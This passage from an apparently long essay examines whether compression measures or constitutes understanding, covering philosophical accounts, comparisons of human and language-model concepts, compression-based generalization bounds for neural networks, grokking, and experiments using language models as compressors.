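A better reply is to add interventions to the data. Someone saws ten of the poles in half and shines a floodlight on ten other shadows so that only half of each remains visible. A system that treats the pole as the cause predicts that the sawn poles will have shorter shadows and that the poles with floodlit shadows will stay the same height. These predictions are all correct, so Alice sends no corrections. A system that treats the shadow as the cause predicts that sawing the poles won't change their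 shadows and that the floodlight will shorten the poles. It is wrong twenty times, and at about 10 bits per correction, Alice's message is about 200 bits longer.

This breaks the symmetry only if the message records who changed what, since otherwise a floodlit shadow is just an odd measurement. Somebody must also be able to make the changes, and nobody can double the mass of the Sun. Natural variation is sometimes a substitute. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and its moons obey Kepler's third law with a different constant. That constant follows from Jupiter's mass in Newton's theory, but Kepler's law requires recording it as a separate fact. The reply fails in mathematics, where one proof may explain a theorem better than another but nobody can intervene on a theorem.

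Accepting this reply also means conceding that, on data of this kind, a score in bits is a more finely graded version of the what-if test that philosophers already recommend. The interventions separate cause from effect, and the score only measures the errors. That is enough for the indicator claim, but it is a problem for the constitution claim, because two systems with opposite ideas about cause and effect can compress data from undisturbed flagpoles equally well.

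### A theory its user can use

Henk de Regt treats understanding as an ability. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible to them is that they can foresee its typical consequences without exact calculation. A physicist who finds the kinetic theory intelligible can see at once that heating a gas in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Someone else could type the same equations into a computer and get the pressure to six figures without knowing why it rose, even though their theory is just as short as the physicist's.

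An examiner testing an AI system first has to decide who the user of its theory is. If the users are astronomers, the examiner is testing whether they can follow the theory, and they may understand very little even if the system understands a lot. If the user is the system itself, de Regt's sign is much weaker evidence of understanding, since a computer may find an exact calculation as easy as a rough one.

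Freeborn's definition leaves out psychology so that it can apply to machines, but it keeps the requirement about use. A system understands a property of some target, such as the shape of planetary orbits, if it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorizing it, principles connect the model's terms to the target, and the system can derive the property from the model, at least approximately. A language model that recites Newton's laws but can't work out an orbit fails the last condition. It would also get a poor log loss on new planetary positions, because a law saves no bits unless the system applies it. So, for the system's own understanding, a test on new data already covers most of de Regt's requirement.

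### Wisdom, skill and history

Aristotle thought that people with practical wisdom judge particular cases well without applying explicit rules. Philosophers make similar claims about master craftsmen, wise judges and chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex and often can't explain how. If these people understand something that has no short description, understanding doesn't require compression.

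Queloz and Beckmann reply that people can have a mental model without being able to put it into words. They count a chess grandmaster's feel for a position as a model, and the evidence for it is how the grandmaster plays. Wise people don't store every detail of every predicament they have met, but they handle new ones well, which Queloz and Beckmann take as evidence that wise people have compressed the old ones. In this theory, "prediction" includes expectations about which facts matter in a situation and which remedies will work.

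Doing well on new cases doesn't show that someone has a short model. Some psychologists think that people classify things by comparing them with many stored examples, without any summary, and someone who worked that way could do well with a very long model. But a long model can still shorten the encoding of the data. Suppose a chicken sexer is right about 98 chicks in 100. Recording a chick's sex takes 1 bit for someone who can only guess, and about 0.14 bits for someone who has the sexer's verdict. That saving is the same even if the skill consists of 10,000 remembered chicks and no rule. Tacit skill is therefore good evidence against the idea that understanding needs a short model, but not against the idea that understanding makes data more predictable. The sexer would get full credit on a test based on log loss.

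The accounts differ on whether a skill like the sexer's counts as understanding chicks. Freeborn says that an athlete who reliably catches a ball understands something about how balls move. Queloz and Beckmann reserve "understanding" for success that rests on a mental model. They say that reliable success can also come from strength, reflexes or character, and their example is Achilles, who wins battles mostly this way.

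Understanding in history is harder to describe as compression. An explanation of why the First World War broke out is much longer than the statement that it did, so it doesn't shorten the description of that event. Kepler's third law doesn't save anything with only two planets either, but it can be reused for other planets, whereas the war broke out only once. The explanation can still save bits elsewhere, because it makes the telegrams, troop movements and diaries of July 1914 more predictable. Queloz and Beckmann add that historians have reusable outlines of political pressure, economic pressure and human motives, which help them answer questions such as what would have happened if Franz Ferdinand had survived, though they accept that the compression is modest. An examiner therefore can't use savings to compare understanding across subjects. A historian who saves 2% may understand a period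 as well as anyone could, while a system that saves 30% on planetary positions may have missed Kepler's laws.

### Are human concepts as short as they could be?

If understanding were simply compression, human concepts should be very economical. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared them with the concepts of language models in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. Their human data came from three classic psychology studies from 1973, 1975 and 1978, in which participants rated how well items fit a category, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. For the models, they extracted embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent words, from more than 40 networks with up to 72 billion parameters. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group items whose embeddings lay close together.

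They scored each grouping by adding two quantities. The first is the number of bits that an item's group gives about which item it is. This is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for ten groups of equal size, and lower for fewer groups. The second is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, which rises when a group contains dissimilar items. A lower total means a better balance between having few groups and having coherent ones.

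The models' groups resembled the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer, and BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. The models were much worse at telling typical members of a category from untypical ones, such as robins from penguins among birds. Most models' correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The models' groups also had better totals than the human categories at every number of groups tried. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that are better for flexible reasoning.

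That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. K-means reduces the squared distance between items and the centre of their group, which is one of the two quantities in the score. The human categories were not chosen to reduce that distance, so they were likely to score worse whatever their merits. The result shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters of embeddings, but it does not show whether they are efficient for people.

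Across 13 models, Shani's team found no significant correlation between the compression score and results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). Gemma 2 9B had the best exam result, 72%, and the worst compression score. But with only 13 models, a correlation has to be about 0.55 or stronger to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

Research on colour words suggests that human concepts are economical after all. Researchers weigh how well a word helps a listener identify the colour the speaker has in mind against the number of bits the words carry. A language could range from one word for all colours, which is simple but doesn't help the listener identify a colour, to a separate word for each of 330 shades, which is precise but unwieldy. *Evolution and compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) reproduces an earlier finding that English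 and the languages of the World Color Survey, which covers 110 non-industrialized languages, come close to the best possible trade-off. Linguists have since applied this kind of analysis to grammatical person, words like "this" and "that", and tense, according to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026).

Imel and Zaslavsky then gave colour-naming tasks to 39 language models. Many used a simpler system than English. In a second experiment, a model learned invented colour words from a few examples and used them to name all 330 shades. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. The words started out random and became more efficient over the rounds, as they do when people do the same task. Most of the models tested this way drifted to very simple systems, and only Gemini 2.0 covered the same range of trade-offs as people.

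Human concepts seem economical for what people need to tell each other, though they aren't maximally compressed, since that would mean one word for everything. The colour results give some support to the view that language models lean further towards simplicity than people do, but not to the view that human concepts are wasteful.

### Compression as a shadow

Queloz and Beckmann think people ask whether someone understands a job in order to judge quickly how that person would handle an unusual case. An interviewer can ask for an underlying principle, pose a what-if question or set a hard problem, and notice whether the mistakes follow a pattern or are random. These questions test for a mental model of the domain, and Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of such a model.

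They think four pressures shape these models in people. A model has to predict well and be small enough to remember and think with, though memory alone would allow a fairly untidy one. People also need to show and teach their models to others, which favours a few general principles that an expert can state in conversation.

The theory distinguishes four forms of understanding by how simple the model is and how well it predicts. The boundaries between them are not sharp, and Kepler falls somewhere between Brahe and Newton.

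| Form | Model | Predictions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nascent | complex | weak | Brahe's tables |
| Schematic | simple | weak | a historian's account of a period |
| Elegant | simple | strong | Newton's laws |
| Opaque | complex | strong | many neural networks, large climate models |

Simulations of colour naming give the social part of the theory some indirect support. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained networks to play a game of telling colours apart. The networks developed names that balanced accuracy and simplicity much as human languages do, and this result depended on the networks having to communicate in discrete symbols. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2024), networks arrived at human-like names when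 they combined communication with learning from earlier generations, and neither alone gave the same outcome. The two studies seem to disagree about whether communication is enough. Both concern colour vocabularies, which are very different from a theory of planetary motion, so the idea that physicists want short laws partly because they have to teach them remains a plausible conjecture.

The opaque form matters most for judging AI. Queloz and Beckmann count it as understanding if the model is sensitive to the structure of the domain. But an examiner can't see which structure a model is sensitive to by looking through its billions of parameters, and a network full of shortcuts may look much the same. Queloz and Beckmann count a clear explanation as good evidence of understanding, at least in humans, but a language model's fluency is a poor guide. The examiner is left with the system's predictions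 on new data, its answers to hard cases and what-if questions, and the pattern of its errors.

### Disagreement about today's networks

Some computer scientists hold the constitution claim without qualification. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, write that "to understand is to compress". They designed a network, the Spectrum VAE, so that they could calculate its description length. It turns an input, such as a picture, into a row of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. Numbers below a threshold become zero, and Zhang and Liu call the combination of positions that stay nonzero a spiking pattern. The values at those positions need only be precise enough to keep the error in the rebuilt picture within a chosen limit. If a pattern has three positions and 16 levels are enough for each, there are 4,096 possible settings,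 so specifying one takes 12 bits.

Zhang and Liu argue that the description is shortest when the network uses as few patterns as possible, and that each pattern then stands for one class of data. A network would thus arrive at meaningful classes just by compressing. They ran no experiments, and they assume that a network that performs well on enough training data will also perform well on new data.

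Even if the theory is right, the classes may not be the ones a scientist wants. The network's error covers the whole picture, and in many photographs of birds the background takes up more space than the bird. Sorting the photographs by background, such as lake or forest, could save more bits than sorting them by species. The theory can't rule this out, because its only criterion is the length of the description.

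The identity view and the shadow view also differ on ordinary neural networks. Zhang and Liu hold that a network trained only to reduce its prediction error doesn't understand what it learns, partly because its training doesn't rigorously minimize description length. Queloz and Beckmann allow that such a network may understand a good deal, though in an opaque way. Freeborn takes an intermediate position, the fractured understanding hypothesis, on which today's networks often capture real regularities, but in many separate pieces that share few principles and use terms that don't match the domain's natural variables.

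The disagreement affects what an examiner should count as understanding. Suppose a 14-gigabyte model predicts the positions of Mars as well as Newton's theory does. Zhang and Liu would have to say that it falls far short of understanding, because its description is much longer than the shortest possible one. Queloz and Beckmann could say that it understands the motion of Mars if its predictions come from the structure of that motion, though less deeply than someone with an equally accurate short theory. An examiner can test where the predictions come from by changing the conditions, but nobody can check how far a model's description is from that minimum length.

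## Whether compression explains why neural networks generalize

Statisticians have traditionally treated a perfect fit to the data as a sign of overfitting. Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples and fit those examples perfectly, yet many do well on new data. One popular explanation is that a trained network is much simpler than its parameter count suggests, because what it has learned can be written in few bits. If that is right, the number of bits should help an examiner predict how a network will do on new data.

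### Networks that can memorize anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made this a famous puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using 50,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The network learned to label every training photograph correctly and got 86% of the test photographs right. They then gave each training photograph a random label, so that a cat might be labelled "truck", and trained the same kind of network in the same way. It again matched every training label, but it scored 9.8% on the test photographs, about what guessing achieves with ten classes.

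Networks also fitted the labels when random pixels replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network learned 95% of the random labels. Training took longer on random labels than on real ones, but only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that comes to about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in their network.

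The standard guarantee in machine learning applies to families of models that are too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels. If such a family fits real labels well, this is unlikely to be luck, so the training error is a good guide to the error on new data. The guarantee doesn't cover a family that can fit random labels. Using the same architecture and training procedure, Zhang and colleagues found a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 percentage points with real labels and 90 points with random ones. The explanation for this difference has to involve the data. Techniques that discourage complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large parameters, don't explain it. Turning them on raised test accuracy from 86% to 89% at most, and most of the networks could still fit random labels with them on.

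The number of parameters is also a poor measure of complexity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews experiments from 2019 in which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made models steadily larger. The test error first fell, then rose until the models were just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Conversely, the family of curves y = sin(ax) has only one parameter, a, but it can separate arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points into two classes in every possible way.

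Description length is a natural candidate for explaining generalization because it depends on the data. Someone who has the photographs can compress their real labels but not random ones.

### How many bits a trained network takes

At 32 bits per parameter, the network that memorized CIFAR-10 takes 53 million bits to write down, while the labels it memorized take only 166,000 bits, or 3.32 per label. The larger number overstates the network's description length. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the architecture, the starting parameters and the training procedure, including its random choices, and Bob also has the photographs. Alice can send Bob the 166,000 bits of labels, and he can run the training to get exactly the same network. Given what Bob already has, describing the network therefore takes at most 166,000 bits, however many parameters it has. The rest of the 53 million bits record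 details that follow from the starting parameters and the training procedure.

For random labels, this is about the best that Alice can do. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) proves that any code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 21 bits. For real labels she can do much better with a prequential code, in which the network learns from the labels sent so far and its predictions shorten the code for the next ones. Blier and Ollivier measured the difference on CIFAR-10. For codes that send the parameters, the table counts only the parameters and leaves out the bits needed to correct the remaining errors.

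| What Alice sends | Bits | Compared with plain labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | 166,000 | 1 | 10% (guessing) |
| Parameters at 32 bits each | over 428 million | over 2,500 times | 93% |
| Parameters in a compressed format | over 14 million | over 83 times | 93% |
| Variational code | 89,000 | 0.54 | under 70% |
| Prequential code | 45,300 | 0.27 | 93% |

On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, the prequential code took 4,100 bits to encode the labels, about 2% of their uncompressed length. The network got 99.5% of test digits right.

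The 45,300 bits cover both the labels and the network. The variational code, by contrast, encodes the parameters themselves, each only as precisely as the task requires. Blier and Ollivier were surprised by how poorly it compressed, since it seems a sensible way to find short descriptions. The networks it compressed best were small and inaccurate. Measured description length therefore depends heavily on the method, and a long description may only mean that nobody has found a good code.

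The prequential code is also inefficient early on because large networks overfit the first few examples and make confident mistakes, which take many bits to correct. In one run, the network's predictions were saving bits on each new label after 1,000 photographs, but the total code was not shorter than a plain list of the labels until 5,000.

These measurements refute the argument that neural networks have too many parameters to be compressing anything. But they don't explain why networks generalize. A prequential code is short because the network predicts each new batch of labels well after training on the earlier ones, which is what generalization means.

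Blier and Ollivier also say that no learning occurs when a network is trained on random labels, which is true of the labels but not of the photographs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then on new photographs with real labels. The first round of training sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, so the networks must have learned something about photographs. A code for the labels leaves this out because Bob already has the photographs.

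### A guarantee from a short description

Learning theory offers a more direct link between compression and generalization. Suppose someone writes down a rule for labelling photographs and then tries it on n examples. By luck, its error rate on those examples may be lower than its true error rate, the rate over the whole source of examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it is lower by more than g is at most e^(−2ng²). With 50,000 examples, the chance that it is too low by more than one percentage point is less than one in 20,000.

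A network is harder to judge, because training selects it from a vast number of candidates after seeing the examples, and some of those candidates will have been lucky. The solution is to fix a code for all the candidates in advance. If we are willing to be wrong with probability d, we give a candidate whose codeword has L bits a share 2^−L of that risk. By Kraft's inequality the shares add up to no more than d. Setting e^(−2ng²) equal to d × 2^−L and solving for g gives the simplest compression bound. With probability at least 1 − d, for every candidate at once,

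test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n).

Here is what it allows for 50,000 examples and d = 0.05.

| Length of the network's description, L | Largest gap between test and training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 2.63 |

With 10,000 bits, a network that makes no mistakes in training is wrong on at most 26% of new photographs. A million bits give a limit of 263%, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 100%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, as *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains. For 50,000 examples the bound becomes vacuous at about 144,000 bits. A list of random labels takes 166,000, so the bound promises nothing about a network that has only stored them, and it shouldn't. (The comparison is loose, because the code must not depend on the training photographs, and Alice's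 list relies on Bob having them.)

The bound is very cautious. To guarantee a gap of one percentage point with 50,000 examples, the network's description would have to fit into ten bits. Suppose that 5% of the training labels are wrong at random and the network has memorized them all. Any description of the network then has to include which labels are wrong and what they are. That takes about 22,000 bits, so the bound can't guarantee a gap smaller than 39 percentage points. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out more generally that the true gap for such a network can't be below 5 percentage points, however much data there is.

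The proof also doesn't require a short codeword to belong to a simple network. Before seeing any data, someone could give a ten-bit codeword to a very complicated network, and if that network then fitted the data, the guarantee would be just as strong as for a simple one. A small set of networks chosen in advance is unlikely to contain one that fits well by luck, whether or not the networks are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who said in 1978 that the appeal to simplicity in such arguments is "only incidental".

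Sharing a description between tasks strengthens the guarantee. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a bound that Zakerinia and colleagues proved in 2025 for a group of networks with parts in common. The bound pools the examples from all the tasks and counts the common part only once. Suppose ten tasks have 5,000 examples each, the common part takes 8,000 bits, and each task adds 200 bits. The total is 10,000 bits for 50,000 examples, so the average gap is at most 0.26. A network trained on one task alone would need 8,200 bits for 5,000 examples, which allows a gap of up to 0.75. This resembles Friedman's argument that mechanics explains more when several laws follow from it.

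### Bounds for language models

A useful bound for a large network requires describing the network in few bits per training example. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Zhou and colleagues did this by removing or rounding parameters, then checking that the network still worked. Lotfi and colleagues later improved on this by training only a small number of combinations of the parameters, so a few numbers described everything the network had learned.

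*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for language models, including models with more than 800 million parameters. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that these guarantees applied only to heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that produced ungrammatical text. Part of the problem was that the earlier paper counted each document as one example. The 2024 paper gets far more examples by counting each token, and its bounds extend to models with 70 billion parameters.

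The best bounds so far come from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026). A prequential code uses most of its bits to reproduce the exact training text, although a different sample of similar text would have trained the model just as well. In the new method, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a student model. Each copy generates the same long list of candidate batches of text, using random numbers that both Alice and Bob can reproduce. Alice also has a teacher model, which is learning from real text. She uses it to choose one of the candidates, so that the chosen batches have the same statistics as text the teacher generates, and sends Bob only the candidate's number. Both students train on that batch and generate a new list. The message is very short when the student and teacher agree, because almost any batch will do, and it gets longer only as the teacher differs from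 the student.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on models with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens. The method used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the ratio that uses computing power most efficiently, the description came to roughly one bit per parameter. The previous best bounds came from rounding each parameter to 4 bits.

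For a language model, the bound applies to log loss instead of an error rate, so it adds a penalty in bits per token to the training loss. With 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the main term of the penalty is about 0.5 bits per token if the model is described with one bit per parameter, and about 2.2 with four. Another term, which depends partly on how much the loss varies, adds at least 0.4 bits per token with one bit per parameter and 0.8 with four. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so even the four-bit guarantee is informative.

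Qiu and colleagues found that larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller models with the same loss. Among models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the number of bits per parameter also fell as the models grew. If that trend continues, the guaranteed gap between training loss and loss on new text will shrink towards zero. They also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the description grew faster, and the bound was best after about one pass through the data. The gap between the model's training loss and its actual loss on new text also widened with more passes.

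The guarantee applies to the student, which imitates a model trained in the ordinary way, and not to that model itself. An examiner could calculate the length of the messages without sending them, but would need access to the training data and about 2.3 times as much computing as ordinary training takes. It would be hard to apply the method to a finished commercial model from outside.

### Prequential regret

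Yang and colleagues propose a measure that needs only a record of training: the regret, or the number of bits a prequential code uses beyond what the finished model would need. For a network that labels images, they split the training set into 40 blocks of increasing size and encode the labels in each block after the first with a network trained on the blocks before it. They then subtract the final network's log loss on all the training labels from the total code length.

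Researchers had long suspected that the regret contains the description length of the network. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this. They show that, on average, the regret is at least as long as a description of the trained parameters in a code that gives short codewords to parameters the training procedure would often reach from the same images with other possible labels. The proof assumes that the trained network gives the training labels at least as much probability as someone could who knew only the parameters and the training procedure. This assumption fails for networks that fit the data badly. It can also fail when a network has memorized so much that its parameters practically reveal the labels, so the theorem may not cover networks trained on random labels. Nobody can check the assumption directly for a real network.

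From this result they derive a bound on test error, for a fixed pool of images split at random into training and test sets. They report no values for it, and as it stands it permits a test error of 100%, however small the regret is. The proof requires the code to state which images are in the training set, which takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If a network is right about every training image and wrong about every test image, the chance that a random split would produce this is about one in 2^39,000. The 39,000 extra bits loosen the bound just enough to allow for an event that unlikely. The same happens with other numbers of images.

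That leaves the experiments as the main evidence. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, with three architectures and various training settings. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the correlation between the regret and the gap between training and test performance was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in log loss or in errors. They also trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and again report correlations above 0.9. Three of these networks had a negative regret, which can't be a length. These were small networks trained with such a strong penalty on large parameters that they classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly.

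A correlation of 0.92 is high, but part of it is built into the measure. Finzi and colleagues point out that the losses in a prequential code are in effect estimates of the test loss, because the network encodes each batch before training on it. A network with a high regret has done badly on one batch of new images after another, so we should expect it to do badly on the test images too. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that short descriptions cause generalization, though the regret is useful to someone who has no test set to spare.

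*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) subtracts the finished network's loss on test data, instead of training data, from the length of the prequential code. Suppose a network memorizes 50,000 random labels but, while learning, gives all ten classes equal probability for any photograph it hasn't seen. The prequential code takes 166,000 bits. The finished network can encode the training labels in almost no bits, so its regret is about 166,000 bits, all of it from memorization. On new photographs with random labels it still does no better than chance, so the excess description length is about zero. An examiner who wants to know what a network has learned about a domain should prefer the version that uses test data.

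### The information bottleneck

The measures so far count the bits needed to describe a network. Another line of research counts the bits that a network keeps about each input. Before a network labels a photograph, it turns it into a series of internal representations, which are lists of numbers. In 2000 Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed that a good representation discards as much information about the input as possible while keeping what is needed to predict the answer. They called this the information bottleneck. For a photograph of a cat on a sofa, the ideal representation would keep the features that show it is a cat and drop the colour of the sofa.

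In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the idea to neural networks. They predicted that training would have a fitting phase, in which the representations gain information about the labels, and then a compression phase, in which they lose irrelevant information about the inputs. They expected the compression phase to produce generalization. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017.

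The finding did not hold up in general. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the dispute. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that the compression phase can depend on the mathematical function the network's units apply, and Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks can generalize without compressing. Part of the trouble was that compression is hard to measure. A network without randomness usually turns different photographs into at least slightly different lists of numbers, so in principle each list identifies its photograph exactly and no information is lost. Researchers can get a useful measure of compression only by rounding the numbers, and the result depends on how they round.

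Hassan Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also exposed a logical gap in the theory. A network's first stage could be a lookup table that replaces each training photograph with its label. This representation has only ten possible values, so it keeps at most 3.3 bits about each photograph, and it predicts the training labels perfectly. It is ideal by the bottleneck criterion, which measures the bits in the representation but not the 166,000 bits in the table. But the network can't handle new photographs.

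Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues corrected this in 2023 by adding a term for how much the first stage depends on the training data. With that term, they proved the first rigorous generalization bound based on the information bottleneck. Yang and colleagues show that the added term is never larger than the average description length of the network's parameters. The corrected theory is therefore much closer to a two-part code, which counts the length of the codebook as well as the length of the message.

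On the 540 CIFAR-10 networks, the correction raised the correlation with the gap in log loss from 0.72 to 0.84 and with the gap in errors from 0.57 to 0.72, both below the 0.92 for regret. For ranking the networks by their gap in log loss, however, an uncorrected version that averages over the layers did as well as the corrected one (0.85 against 0.84). So the correction matters more for the theory than for ranking ordinary networks, none of which is a lookup table.

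Conklin and colleagues have revived the idea of two phases for language models. They found that the representations of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, first gained information during training and then slowly moved towards the theoretical limit on compression. Smaller models achieved little compression late in training. The estimates rely on simplifications, such as treating the input as a single token instead of all the text before it, because most long passages occur only once. It is still unclear whether the compression makes the models generalize or both come with longer training.

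### Sudden late generalization

Most of this evidence compares different networks. Grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, lets researchers watch a single network go from memorizing to generalizing. They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic with remainders, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. One task was division on a clock with 97 hours, and the network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. After about 1,000 training steps, it got nearly all of the training problems right but almost none of the others. After about a million, it got nearly all of the others right too.

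Description length offers one explanation for this. Memorizing 4,656 answers at 6.6 bits each takes about 31,000 bits, far too many for the compression bound to guarantee anything. A program for division with remainders might take 200 bits, which would limit the gap to 0.12. If something in the training process favours short descriptions, the network should eventually replace the memorized table with the rule. In many of these experiments, weight decay does this by constantly pulling all parameters towards zero.

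Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered such a network in 2023. It had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours by turning numbers into angles and combining rotations. The parts that did this formed gradually while the network still relied on memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped suddenly when weight decay removed the memorized answers, which were no longer needed.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), Branton DeMoss and colleagues tracked a network's description length during training. They rounded its parameters as coarsely as they could without hurting its performance, then compressed the result and measured its size. The description length grew while the network memorized and shrank when it began to generalize. Networks trained without any penalty on complexity kept memorizing, and their description lengths stayed high.

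This is better evidence for a causal link than a correlation between finished networks, because the researchers changed the pressure to be simple and generalization changed with it. But weight decay also has other effects on training, and researchers have produced grokking without it. The tasks are also unusual, because a table of sums follows an exact, noiseless rule far shorter than the table. A network can therefore be much simpler if it learns the rule instead of memorizing the table. The choice between the two is rarely so clear in scientific data.

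### Cause, and data of the same kind

Training a network to have a short description doesn't reliably improve generalization. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, the variational code, which is designed to minimize description length, produced networks with under 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training reached 93%. The prequential code for the ordinary networks was also half as long as the variational code. A defender of the compression explanation can therefore blame the variational networks' low accuracy on poor compression, but the shorter description still came from training that didn't aim for one.

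Compression bounds prove that a network with a short enough description generalizes, but they don't explain why training finds such networks. Many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and some of them would fail on all other data. Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models, the standard training method picks the perfect fit with the smallest parameters. Many researchers describe preferences like this as a form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation relies on the word "simplicity" where earlier ones relied on a theorem. A preference for small parameters helps only if the data happen to suit it.

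Compression bounds rely on the same assumption. They are tight only when a model that is short in the code chosen beforehand can fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider why such a model might exist. Perhaps the world is simple, but that is hard to believe as a general claim, and citing the success of machine learning as evidence would be circular, since that success is what the claim was supposed to explain. Perhaps the data are simple, partly because people select, clean and arrange them. Brahe's tables fit the second suggestion well, since he recorded positions in the sky and little else about those nights.

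Every bound in this section also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, and the basic version assumes that the examples are independent. Astronomical records fit these assumptions poorly. If a researcher picks test nights at random from nineteen years of Mars positions, most of them fall between two training nights, and a network can do well by interpolating. A bound calculated this way covers other nights from the same nineteen years, but not the twentieth year or how Mars would move if the Sun had twice the mass.

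Even for data from the same source, the guarantee covers only the average error. A network with an error rate of 1% could be wrong about every eclipse if eclipses made up less than 1% of its records.

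## Tests that already score AI systems by compression

Most of the guarantees described above require access to a network's training data. Scoring a finished language model is simpler, because anyone who can see the probabilities it assigns can calculate its log loss on any text. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, because he believed that doing it well takes intelligence. Researchers have since scored language models by compression and checked whether the best compressors also get the best exam results.

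### Language models as compressors

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used language models to compress three one-gigabyte files: the start of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, small greyscale patches cut from photographs, and recorded English speech. They split each file into 2,048-byte pieces and used the models' probabilities for arithmetic coding. The models could adapt to earlier data within a piece but carried nothing over to the next.

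The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Gzip and LZMA2 are general-purpose compression programs, like zip. PNG is an image format and FLAC is an audio format.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
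| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla mainly on text, yet it compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract reports that Chinchilla reduced photographs to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. A small network trained only on the first tenth of a Wikipedia file compressed the rest of that file well, but it more than doubled the size of the photographs because it confidently predicted the wrong data. The large models avoided this by picking up the patterns in each piece of data as they processed it.

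Compressing speech recordings doesn't mean that Chinchilla understands speech. A 2,048-byte piece holds at most about an eighth of a second of sound, which is too short for most words. The savings probably come from simple local patterns in the recording, such as each sound measurement being close to the one before, more than from patterns in the language.

Any code implies a set of probabilities, so Delétang's team also used gzip to generate data. To choose the next byte, their method appends each possible byte to the data so far and checks how much longer the compressed file becomes. A byte that adds 2 bits counts as 256 times as probable as one that adds 10. They gave gzip and Chinchilla the left half of every row of pixels in a photograph and had each fill in the right half. Neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's was much noisier. The method handicaps gzip somewhat, because gzip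 saves space by recognizing longer strings and the method considers only one byte at a time.

### Whether the model's size counts

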